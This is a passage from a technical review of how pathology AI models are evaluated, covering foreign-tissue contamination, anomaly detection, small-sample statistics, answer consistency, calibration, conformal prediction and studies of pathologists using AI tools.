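| Detect prostate cancer | Bladder, 10% | False alarms 20 → 51, of 314 cancer-free cases |

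Decidual arteriopathy is an abnormality of blood vessels in the lining of the pregnant womb, associated with high blood pressure in pregnancy. With 10% prostate tissue, the model's accuracy at detecting it fell almost to chance. Prostate tissue caused missed cases, while bladder tissue caused false alarms. In the placental lesion test, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891, although the number of clots falsely detected rose more than sixfold.

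Foreign patches often received more weight than the patient's own. The group also took the ten bladder patches that the prostate model had weighted most heavily and added them to every prostate case. These patches cover 0.033 square millimetres in total, but adding them produced a false-positive rate of 97%. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the patches for their effect. The bladder slide also came from a low-grade tumour, so the model may have been reacting to real tumour tissue from the wrong organ.

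The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Irmakci and colleagues used only one slide of each foreign tissue, and their image encoders had learned from ordinary photographs instead of pathology images. But the problem also occurs outside simulations. Irmakci and colleagues cite one study in which a floater caused a false diagnosis of metastatic breast cancer, and another in which stomach tissue picked up by the biopsy needle led to a false diagnosis of pancreatic cancer.

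Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with vision-language models. The result would probably depend on how a model combines its patches. MR-PLIP bases a slide's diagnosis on the best-matching patches, so a few patches of foreign tissue could determine the diagnosis. KEEP uses the share of tissue assigned to each diagnosis, which 1% of foreign tissue can change by only about one percentage point. However, many metastases in CAMELYON16 fill less than 1% of the tissue, so any detector sensitive enough to find them may also react to a piece of foreign tissue of the same size. A pathology assistant could in theory mention that a slide contains bladder tissue, and testers could easily ask it to list the tissues present.

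### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what common tissue looks like and flags tissue that looks different. It doesn't need examples of each rare disease, but it can't name the diseases it flags.

Dippel and colleagues built image-only detectors for stomach and colon biopsies at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The ten most common findings there make up about 90% of cases, and the other 10% include 56 diseases. "Common" covers some diseases as well as normal tissue, such as chronic gastritis in the stomach. Their best method, called outlier exposure, has three steps:

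1. A network learns to distinguish patches with common stomach findings from patches of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver. The other organs stand in for rare diseases, which the network never sees.
2. For each patch of a new slide, the network gives the probability that it belongs to the "other" group. This is the patch's anomaly score.
3. The slide's score is the average over the 10% of patches with the highest scores.

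The colon detector works the same way. In the Berlin test, which included 100 uncommon cases per organ, Dippel and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, the AUROC was 94.5% for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon, after the group excluded slides with marked tears. Cancers received some of the highest scores.

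The detector missed two subtle colon conditions, pseudomelanosis coli (a harmless brown discolouration) and intestinal spirochaetosis (an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria along the surface). The detector also performed poorly on collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two types of inflammation that pathologists often need special stains to confirm. Some changes in the structure of the colon lining are hardly visible within a single patch, whatever the method.

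Catching every uncommon disease leaves many ordinary cases for people to read. These are the shares of cases that the detector could clear at different settings:

| Uncommon cases flagged | Stomach cleared, % | Colon cleared, % | Colon, without the two missed conditions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2 | 4.2 | 22.3 |
| 99% | 51.9 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| 95% | 72.9 | 38.2 | 85.2 |

In LMU's *AI in medicine*, a senior member of the team says AI could diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases automatically. The table supports this for the colon only if the two missed conditions are excluded. The 100% figure also comes from a threshold chosen to catch every uncommon case in that particular set, so it is less reassuring than it sounds.

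Such a detector should also flag many floaters, since it learned to treat other organs as abnormal. It can't distinguish a floater from a rare disease, so a pathologist has to check what it flags. Irmakci and colleagues argue that software for removing foreign tissue automatically would have to recognise every tissue in every diseased state, or it might discard an unusual tumour as contamination.

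In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language system to recognise unknown diseases that resemble known ones, partly by generating difficult artificial examples. The system outperformed existing methods on three public medical datasets, but a hospital would still need to test it on its own slides.

### What 30 cases without a miss can show

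Suppose a model finds all 30 cases of a rare cancer in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a model misses none of 30 cancers, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/30, or 10%, by the rule of three. The exact limit is 9.5%, so the model could still miss almost one cancer in ten. A single miss among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

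| Cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be up to, % |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 |

The smallest hepatoblastoma subtype in the Shanghai data has 10 slides. He et al. split such small groups roughly in half between training and testing, leaving about five slides for testing. Even a perfect score on those five would be compatible with missing 45% of cases.

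The rule counts independent patients, so 30 slides from 12 children don't count as 30 cases. It also doesn't apply separately to each disease in a mixed group. Of the 19 malignant diagnoses in Dippel and colleagues' stomach set, 9 have only one slide each. A good result on the whole group is some evidence of how a model performs on that mix of cancers, but almost no evidence of how it performs on any one of those nine.

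### When cases are scarce

If a disease appears in 1 of every 2,000 biopsies and a laboratory handles 20,000 a year, collecting 30 cases takes three years. Several hospitals could collect them much sooner by pooling their archives. Each hospital should also supply common cases that look similar, so that the model can't infer the diagnosis from features specific to one hospital's slides. The developer also has to decide how many cases to use for training, and with very few it may be better to keep them all for the test.

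Some diseases will remain too rare to test, and the developer should list them as exclusions. The developer should also report the number of patients tested for each diagnosis, including diagnoses with none. A general warning such as "not for use on rare tumours" would be much less useful, because pathologists don't know that a tumour is rare until it has been diagnosed. Yuan and colleagues have published HiPath's full list of terms, so a laboratory can at least check which of its own diagnoses are missing.

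An exclusion therefore needs a way to pass unfamiliar cases to a pathologist, through an anomaly detector or the model's own abstention. The laboratory has to plan for the extra reading. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 stomach biopsies, 100 of them with uncommon findings, and set the Berlin detector to flag 95% of those 100. If the published clearance rate of 72.9% applies to the 900 common cases, pathologists would receive 339 biopsies, of which 244 show nothing uncommon. The other 661 would go to the model, including 5 with diseases that may be missing from its training data.

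## Are the answers consistent, and does the model know when it may be wrong?

A vision-language model can give a different diagnosis when someone rewords the question, and some models do so even when asked exactly the same question twice. Average accuracy often hides this inconsistency. A reliable warning from the model would limit the harm, but in tests so far, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

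### Same accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model answers a question about ten patients' slides, and a second pathologist then asks the same question in other words.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Second wording | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

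The model gets 7 of 10 right both times, but patients 1, 2, 8 and 9 receive different diagnoses. Accuracy only reflects the balance between answers that improve and answers that get worse:

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / cases = (2 − 2) / 10 = 0

The flip rate counts every changed answer, so in this example it is at least 40%. A hospital can measure it without a reference standard. If two answers about one slide conflict, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate over the two wordings is at least half the flip rate. In the example, that minimum is 20%, and the actual error rate is 30%.

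A low flip rate proves little by itself. A program that answers "benign" to everything never changes its answer.

### Rewording the question

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Virginia measured flip rates by paraphrasing multiple-choice questions about slides from TCGA and BCNB, while keeping the slide and the correct answer the same. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers from SlideChat, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and a text-only Qwen3 model, but did not measurably change the accuracy of any of them.

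They also varied the framing, using a different introductory sentence or a line that gave the model a role. Combined with paraphrasing, this changed 25% of answers. SlideChat was the most stable of the four, yet it changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. Its relative stability isn't very reassuring, because it scores about the same without the slide.

Zhang and colleagues call this instability disqualifying for clinical use. That standard is strict, given how often pathologists disagree with each other, but a pathologist's diagnosis shouldn't depend on how a colleague phrases the request. A report recording the model's answer also wouldn't show that another phrasing would have changed it.

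Contrastive models have a related problem because the user has to write out each candidate diagnosis. In *PathLang*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on 13,079 slides from five public datasets of prostate, colon, brain and lymph-node tissue. They prepared five paraphrases for each diagnosis, such as "Nodal metastatic carcinoma" and "Metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node", and pathologists checked the paraphrases.

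KEEP was the most consistent model, but on average it gave the same answer under all five paraphrases for only about 30% of slides. The other eight models ranged from 0.4% to 15%. These are some of the results behind the averages, in per cent:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with each of the five paraphrases | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP, CAMELYON16 | 62.8, 62.6, 59.8, 60.8, 61.3 | 78.1 |
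| KEEP, CAMELYON17 | 62.7, 60.7, 67.1, 57.1, 12.0 | 0.0 |
| QuiltNet, CAMELYON16 | 40.2, 44.0, 59.8, 58.5, 40.2 | 0.0 |

On CAMELYON16, calling every slide cancerous scores about 40%, and calling every slide clean scores about 60%. QuiltNet's scores are close to these two figures, so the paraphrase may have switched it from giving one answer for every slide to giving the other. KEEP's result on this dataset is steadier, but it is barely better than calling every slide clean.

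This low accuracy limits what PathLang can show. A model that is poor at diagnosis changes its answers easily, and all nine models used a simple rule to combine patches. A system that diagnosed whole slides well might give much more consistent answers.

A laboratory can set the wording of each diagnosis in the software so that pathologists never type it, but it still has to choose that wording. Averaging several wordings is not a reliable alternative. On CAMELYON17, averaging all nine available wordings of each diagnosis raised MUSK's accuracy from about 27% to 60% but lowered PathGen-CLIP's from about 30% to 8%.

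Small changes in the wording of captions can change a model's accuracy. Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, introduced a benchmark called Histo-VL and tried ten ways of captioning the same tissue classes. CONCH's balanced accuracy was 66.5% with captions of the form "a photomicrograph showing adipose tissue", but 39.8% with the form "presence of adipose tissue". QuiltNet's varied by only 7 points.

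The same group then introduced typing errors by swapping, replacing or removing letters. These are balanced accuracies on a set of lung patches, in per cent:

| Model | Correct spelling | Letters swapped | Letters replaced | Letters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.4 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 74.0 |
| PLIP | 81.0 | 15.4 | 32.1 | 15.5 |
| QuiltNet | 75.3 | 47.8 | 64.2 | 56.7 |

Spelling errors in the prompt sometimes raised scores. On a set of breast patches, swapping letters raised CONCH's score from 54.3% to 75.4%. The original score was near the 50% expected from guessing, so the gain is more likely luck than a benefit of misspelling. A spell-checker would catch most such errors.

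Some changes to a prompt's wording should change the answer, because they change the information the model has. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* tested prompts on 3,507 slides of digestive tissue from a Montreal hospital and found that performance fell as the prompts described the anatomy less precisely. A consistency test therefore has to keep details such as the organ's name the same.

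### Asking the same question again

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, asked six general-purpose models whether a breast image was malignant or benign, repeating the question five times, each in a new session. Each answer had to include a confidence score from 0 to 100. The models, as available in March 2026, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.3, Grok 4.2 and three versions of Claude (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).

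Of the 58 images, 26 were malignant. The models received the stained image, a black-and-white mask that marked only some of the cell nuclei, or both.

| What the model saw | Accuracy, % | Average stated confidence | Images with at least one changed answer in five runs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 69.4 | 79.8 | 40.5 |
| Mask only | 49.6 | 67.6 | 76.4 |
| Image and mask | 68.0 | 79.5 | 53.7 |

With the mask alone, the models scored below the 55.2% that always answering "benign" would have achieved, but their average stated confidence was still 67.6. This condition tests whether confidence drops when most of the evidence is removed, although nobody would diagnose cancer from such a mask in practice. A well-calibrated model's confidence should have been near 50.

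The averages combine results from very different models. When given the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 2 of the 58 images and was right 99.3% of the time, though the images have long been public and may have been in its training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 86.2% of images. Grok 4.2's most frequent answer was "malignant" for every image, so its answers were consistent but useless for diagnosis.

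These flip rates aren't comparable with those from the rewording tests, because more runs give an answer more chances to change. A model that picks the less likely of two answers 10% of the time would change its answer at least once in five runs on 41% of images.

Some of this variation comes from a setting. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

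probability of a word = e^(its logit / T) / sum of e^(logit / T) over all words

T is the temperature. If two words have logits of 2 and 1, the first word has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As T approaches 0, the first word's probability approaches 100%. Güler and colleagues used the public web versions at their default settings, so they couldn't control the temperature.

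In *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Yurdem, Catak and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models, VILA-M3-8B, LLaVA-Med v1.5 and PRISM, on 100 patches from ARCH. They had each model answer three questions of increasing complexity 30 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, then compared the logits of every pair of runs.

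Two of the models answered less consistently when the questions were harder. On a scale where 1 means the most similar runs, VILA-M3's average similarity was 0.71 for a basic question about cells and 0.40 for a detailed quantitative analysis. LLaVA-Med's fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Yurdem and colleagues describe PRISM as nearly unaffected by temperature, with a similarity above 0.90, but their table of results by temperature shows it falling from 0.99 to 0.03 on the basic question. PRISM also needed a different method of adding randomness, so the study doesn't show which of the three is most consistent.

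The study measured how much the answers varied but did not check whether they were correct. A hospital can set the temperature to 0 so that a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but the model will then repeat wrong answers too, and rewording the prompt can still change the answer.

### What 90% confidence should mean

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A pathologist who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 errors, but there would be 30.

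The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the model also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

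Confidence can also be too low. With varied captions, CONCH classified 76% of bowel tissue patches correctly in the Histo-VL study, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61. Al Majzoub and colleagues report very low confidence throughout, which together with the ECE implies an average confidence of about 15%. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it makes the confidence score useless for deciding which cases need a second look.

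A model's confidence helps find errors only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration doesn't ensure this. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every case is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. In the breast study, average confidence was 5.6 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones with the image, but 0.8 points higher with the mask alone.

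Calibration can also fail when the mix of patients changes, because predictive value depends on how common cancer is. A stated 93% confidence that a slide shows cancer could be accurate for a test set in which half the cases are cancer, but far too high in a clinic where a tenth are.

### Why fluent text carries no probability

Vision-language models learn phrases such as "the findings are consistent with invasive carcinoma" from reports, in which they expressed a pathologist's doubts about another patient. Ordinary training does not ensure that a model uses "consistent with" only when it is right, say, 80% of the time, so the phrase can look like a careful judgement of certainty when it is not. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 51 systems in their 2026 review reported calibrated confidence.

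Developers can try to obtain a number in several ways:

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce those words | Different wordings of one diagnosis split the probability |
| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives the same diagnosis | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | The number is more generated text |

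The probability a model gives its answer can understate its confidence in the diagnosis, because one diagnosis can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model gives "adenocarcinoma" a probability of 40%, "gland-forming carcinoma" 30% and "squamous cell carcinoma" 30%. The first two mean the same thing, so that diagnosis has a total probability of 70%, but the term the model prints has only 40%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each diagnosis has one letter. In both formats, the probability may reflect the question's wording rather than the slide.

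Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, and needs no access to the model's internal scores. If 14 of 20 answers give the same diagnosis, the estimated confidence is 70%, but this takes 20 times as much computing as a single answer. The temperature must be above 0 so that the answers can vary, and the software has to recognise when two differently worded answers agree. Güler and colleagues cite earlier work on clinical questions in which such methods separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. The same work found that the confidence models stated in their answers was consistently too high.

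These numbers all need checking against cases with a known diagnosis. With enough cases, a developer can correct the scale, for example by displaying 70% whenever the model outputs 90%. This fixes the calibration but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Letting the model decline

A model's coverage is the share of cases it answers without abstaining. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage in the hope of removing errors. Take 1,000 cases and a model that would get 100 of them wrong:

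| Cases answered | Errors if confidence is informative | Errors if confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| 500 | 10 (2%) | 50 (10%) |

If the model's confidence is informative, passing 200 cases to pathologists removes 60 errors. If it is uninformative, the error rate among the answered cases stays at 10% at every threshold, and the pathologists catch no more errors than they would by reading 200 cases at random. The mask-only results from the breast study would look like the right-hand column.

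The developer should report the error rate at every level of coverage and choose the confidence threshold using cases that aren't in the final test. Errors that remain at a high threshold are also worth examining separately, because confident wrong answers are the most likely to sway the pathologist who checks them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis on a fixed list a score. For a model that tells two types of lung cancer apart, the steps might be:

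1. The laboratory collects 99 slides with reference diagnoses that the model hasn't seen.
2. For each slide, software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. To allow 10% misses, it sorts the results from low to high and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For a new slide, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

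If the model gives adenocarcinoma 95% and squamous cell carcinoma 5%, the set contains only adenocarcinoma. If it gives 70% and 30%, the set contains both, and the case goes to a pathologist. The guarantee is

probability that the set contains the correct diagnosis ≥ 90%

The 90% coverage holds even for a poor model, which will return both diagnoses more often. But the error rate can be higher than 10% on slides that get only one diagnosis. A set with both diagnoses always includes the correct one, so all the misses fall on the other slides. If 40 of 100 slides get both diagnoses, the remaining 60 could contain 10 misses, an error rate of 17%.

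The guarantee also applies only to the average across all patients. It could be met with 95% coverage for a common form of a disease that makes up nine-tenths of cases and only 45% for a rare form that makes up the other tenth.

The guarantee holds only if new slides come from the same mix as the 99, so it can fail at a new hospital. Suppose a different stain pushes the correct diagnosis below 20% on 25 of every 100 slides. The sets would then contain the right answer only 75% of the time, while the stated rate would still be 90%. The hospital can restore the guarantee by repeating the first three steps with its own slides, provided that its stains, scanners and patients then stay much the same. Recalibration cannot help with a lymphoma if the list of possible diagnoses contains only two lung cancers.

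*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) introduced TRUECAM, which adds two safeguards to a model that distinguishes these same two lung cancers. The first is a network layer designed to preserve distances between inputs, so that slides unlike the training data can be detected before the model classifies them. The second removes patches that are highly ambiguous to the model. Finally, the system applies conformal prediction and abstains when the result is uncertain.

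TRUECAM's developers used 631 TCGA slides of cancers from outside the lung to test whether the system detects unfamiliar tissue. Tissue from a different organ is probably easier to detect than a lung cancer with an unfamiliar stain, so this only partly tests how the system would perform at a new hospital. The journal version, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, reports that TRUECAM improved accuracy, robustness and fairness in both task-specific models and foundation models (large general-purpose encoders).

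All of these tests involved sorting slides into fixed categories, so they are not evidence about pathology assistants that write free text. The four steps require a fixed list of possible answers, which such assistants don't have. A developer could restrict an assistant to a list, or use software to convert each report into a listed diagnosis, but the guarantee would then cover only that diagnosis, not the rest of the report.

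## What do studies with pathologists show, and how should they be designed?

A confidence score protects patients only if the pathologist reading the case acts on it, so researchers have to study pathologists using a model as well as test the model alone. Pathologists usually make fewer mistakes with tools that classify slides, though they sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis because the software suggested a wrong one. Few comparable studies of vision-language models seem to exist, and the closest had only four pathologists.

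### From stored slides to live patients

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model reads archived slides with known diagnoses | The model's own accuracy | Whether anyone diagnoses better with it |
| Reader study | Pathologists read the same archived cases with and without the model | Changes in their accuracy, speed and confidence | How they use it in routine work |
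| Silent trial | The model reads live cases, but its output doesn't affect care | Accuracy on the current mix of patients, and technical failures | The effect on pathologists |
| Prospective study of use | Pathologists use the model on live cases | Reporting times, extra stains, errors in practice | Whether the model caused a change, if there is no comparison group |
| Randomised trial | A random draw decides which cases pathologists read with the model | Whether the model caused a difference | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

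A retrospective test can include pathologists without being a reader study. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared a prostate cancer model with the consensus of 11 pathologists, none of whom used the model. The researchers acknowledge that the result can't show whether the tool would make pathologists faster or more accurate.

Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, describe silent trials as a way to look for errors and workflow problems without influencing patients' treatment. These trials can still overestimate accuracy if experts re-read only the cases on which the model and the pathologist disagree, because any cancer that both missed then counts as a correct answer. The experts should therefore also re-read a random sample of the agreements. The study team also needs a plan for when the silent model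 finds a cancer that the pathologist doesn't, since withholding the finding could harm the patient.

In a randomised trial, the same pathologist may read cases with and without the model. If she learns from its suggestions, she may also improve on the cases she reads without it, which makes the model look less useful than it is. Randomising whole weeks or whole hospitals reduces this problem but requires more cases. Many reader studies are "randomised crossovers", which randomise whether each pathologist starts with or without the model but don't randomise patients' care.

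### What classification tools have shown

In the best-known summary of retrospective tests, a 2024 meta-analysis by McGenity and colleagues, pooled sensitivity was 96.3% and pooled specificity was 93.3%. Simple averages of the same data are lower. Of the 50 models, the 48 for cancer averaged 92% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and the two for other diseases averaged 76% and 88%. The pooled figures are probably higher because they come from a statistical model rather than a simple average.

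Of the 48 pooled studies, 42 had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected cases. Common problems included hand-picked cases, no external validation, and uncertainty about whether training and test data overlapped. Test sets were small, with a median of 113 slides among the studies that reported the number. Models with external validation unexpectedly scored higher than those without. McGenity and colleagues note that studies with external validation often gave raw data only for their internal tests, so the comparison doesn't show that models do better at new hospitals.

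The reader study behind Paige Prostate, the first AI tool in pathology authorised by the FDA (the US regulator), is more informative because it measured pathologists. The software classifies a prostate biopsy slide as suspicious or not, and marks the most suspicious spot. The FDA's decision summary, in a copy hosted by Innolitics, describes how 16 pathologists each read 527 slides without the software and re-read each slide immediately afterwards with its result. They could call a slide cancer or no cancer, or defer the decision until they had more information. These are the averages per pathologist for the 171 slides with cancer:

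| Pathologist's answer | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Deferred | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer | 18.0 | 5.4 |

Sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8% when deferrals counted as detections, and from 75.6% to 80.2% when only firm diagnoses counted. Counting deferrals is reasonable because deferring is often the right response to a tiny, doubtful tumour, but part of the benefit then depends on extra stains and second opinions. Specificity rose by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

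The gains varied a lot between pathologists. Two who had found only about three-quarters of the cancers on their own gained 24 and 19 points in sensitivity, while the other 14 gained 5.3 points on average. Nearly all the gain in specificity came from one pathologist.

The benefit to patients is probably much smaller than 7.3 points. Nearly half of the cancer slides had tumours no larger than 0.5 mm, because the developer deliberately included difficult cases. The pathologists also couldn't order special stains during the study. A patient typically has 12 to 14 biopsies, often with cancer in several, so missing it on one slide doesn't always mean missing the diagnosis. The FDA noted in its announcement that the study did not evaluate the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

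The journal version, *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (2023), covers 18 pathologists and 610 slides. The FDA's analysis left out 83 of these so that each remaining slide came from a different patient. The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* gives the journal version's sensitivities as 88.7% and 96.6%, so the exclusions made little difference to sensitivity.

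Because the pathologists read each slide twice in a row, some corrections may have come from the second look rather than the software. According to the journal version, the software was right about every slide on which the pathologists corrected themselves, so it probably prompted most of the changes. A comparison group that took a second look without the software would have shown how many corrections came from the second look alone. But the order matches the intended use, in which the pathologist reviews the slide before seeing the software's result.

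Counting patients instead of slides can also lower specificity. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* reports results for Paige Prostate on 600 specimens from 100 consecutive patients. Specificity was 93% per specimen but only 78% per patient, because each patient had about six specimens and a false alarm on any one of them flags a patient without cancer. Sensitivity was 99% per specimen and 100% per patient.

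Evidence from clinical use is starting to appear. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports that CONFIDENT P, a prospective study of prostate biopsies, and related work indicate that AI assistance can reduce extra staining without making diagnosis less safe.

Newer tools have produced similar gains in reader studies. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the model. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that readers performed better and read faster with the model across 3,824 readings. They took a four-week break between reading with and without it.

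### Studies of vision-language models

The closest equivalent for a vision-language model is *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), which introduced and tested PathSearch, a tool that finds archived slides similar to a new one. Four pathologists from three medical centres, with 3 to 16 years of experience, diagnosed cases alone and later with the five most similar slides as references. The effect on their performance varied by task and pathologist, but every pathologist became more confident on every task. Pathologists who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

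Other studies put pathologists in a different role:

- *DALPHIN* (2026) compares pathology assistants with pathologists on an open dataset from several centres. A contest of this kind doesn't show how well the two work together.
- For *Pathology Report Generation and Multimodal Representation Learning for Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2025), one pathologist scored reports on moles and melanomas without knowing who or what had written them. The model's reports averaged 3.7 out of 5 and the pathologists' 4.6. On common moles the scores were similar.
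- The researchers behind *TeamPath* (2025) had pathologists evaluate an assistant offline, partly because the pathologists had limited time. They report that the assistant could correct wrong answers and explain its reasoning.
- *Seeing Beyond the Microscope* is a prospective study of GPT-4V and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 20 children's surgical cases at one hospital. The images came from a fluorescence microscope used during surgery, so they weren't ordinary slides.

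In the children's study, sensitivity for tumours reached 100% only after the models also received the results of special stains, which alone can reveal much of the diagnosis. Even if all 20 cases had been tumours, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. Both models are also well behind current ones.

Pathologists at three hospitals graded HistoGPT's reports, and their grades are evidence about the quality of the text. None of these results shows whether pathologists make fewer harmful mistakes when an AI assistant drafts their reports.

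### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. The pathology experiments on it used image-only tools. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides, with and without a model that was right 84% of the time. Average accuracy was 89.8% without the model and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

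That small change combines two large, opposing effects. Using the model multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the model was right, but cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong. By these ratios, a pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone would be right 97% of the time with a correct suggestion and 69% with a wrong one. The pattern held for specialists and trainees, and for easy and difficult tumours.

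Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, found a clearer benefit and a rarer harm. Eight French pathologists read 115 larynx biopsies with and without a model. Of 312 readings of invasive cancers, they missed 35 with the model and, based on their reported sensitivity, about 54 without it.

In 19 of those 35 misses, the model was wrong too. These 19 came from only six slides, most of which had crushed tissue, a misleading cutting angle or a cancer under normal-looking surface tissue. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed the cancer without the model. The software displayed a low confidence score on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists followed its answer anyway. So an informative warning may not help readers who haven't been taught to use it.

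In the third experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample has enough tumour for genetic testing. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only 10 seconds.

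An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. In 29, a participant who had been wrong followed it to a right one. Following the AI therefore slightly reduced the number of right answers at this threshold, although estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average.

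The 7% understates how persuasive a wrong suggestion is, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. A better denominator would be the cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, with 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the wrong answers were further off, by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Participants also relied more on the AI when they were rushed. To estimate how much, Rosbach and colleagues fitted this model:

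final estimate = constant + a × own estimate + b × AI estimate

Without time pressure, the weight on the person's own estimate (a) was 0.57 and the weight on the AI's estimate (b) was 0.41. With time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. If a pathologist's own estimate is 32% and the AI's is 12%, roughly equal weights give a final estimate of about 22%, which is below the threshold.

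More experienced participants relied less on the AI. A 10-second countdown is artificial pressure, though, and a day with too many cases might affect people differently.

### Does human review make an unreliable model safe?

Developers can argue that a model's mistakes matter less if a pathologist checks every answer, and two studies offer some support. In the larynx study, the model misclassified three precancerous lesions as invasive cancer, twice with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. In the Paige Prostate study, each pathologist changed a cancer slide from detected or deferred to clear an average of 0.75 times across 171 slides, and made the opposite change an average of 13.3 times.

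But a pathologist checking an answer isn't independent of it, and the liver study gives a rough idea of how accurate the model has to be for the check to pay off. For the pathologist who is right 90% of the time alone, a correct suggestion adds about 7.5 percentage points and a wrong one costs about 20.5. Assistance breaks even when

model accuracy × 7.5 = (1 − model accuracy) × 20.5

which gives an accuracy of about 73%. Below that, the pathologist would do better without the model. The best general-purpose vision-language models answer about three-quarters of multiple-choice questions on curated images correctly, and most pathology assistants score well below that. The tasks are different, and pathologists may learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong, so 73% isn't a general threshold. It does show that human review can fail to rescue a poor model.

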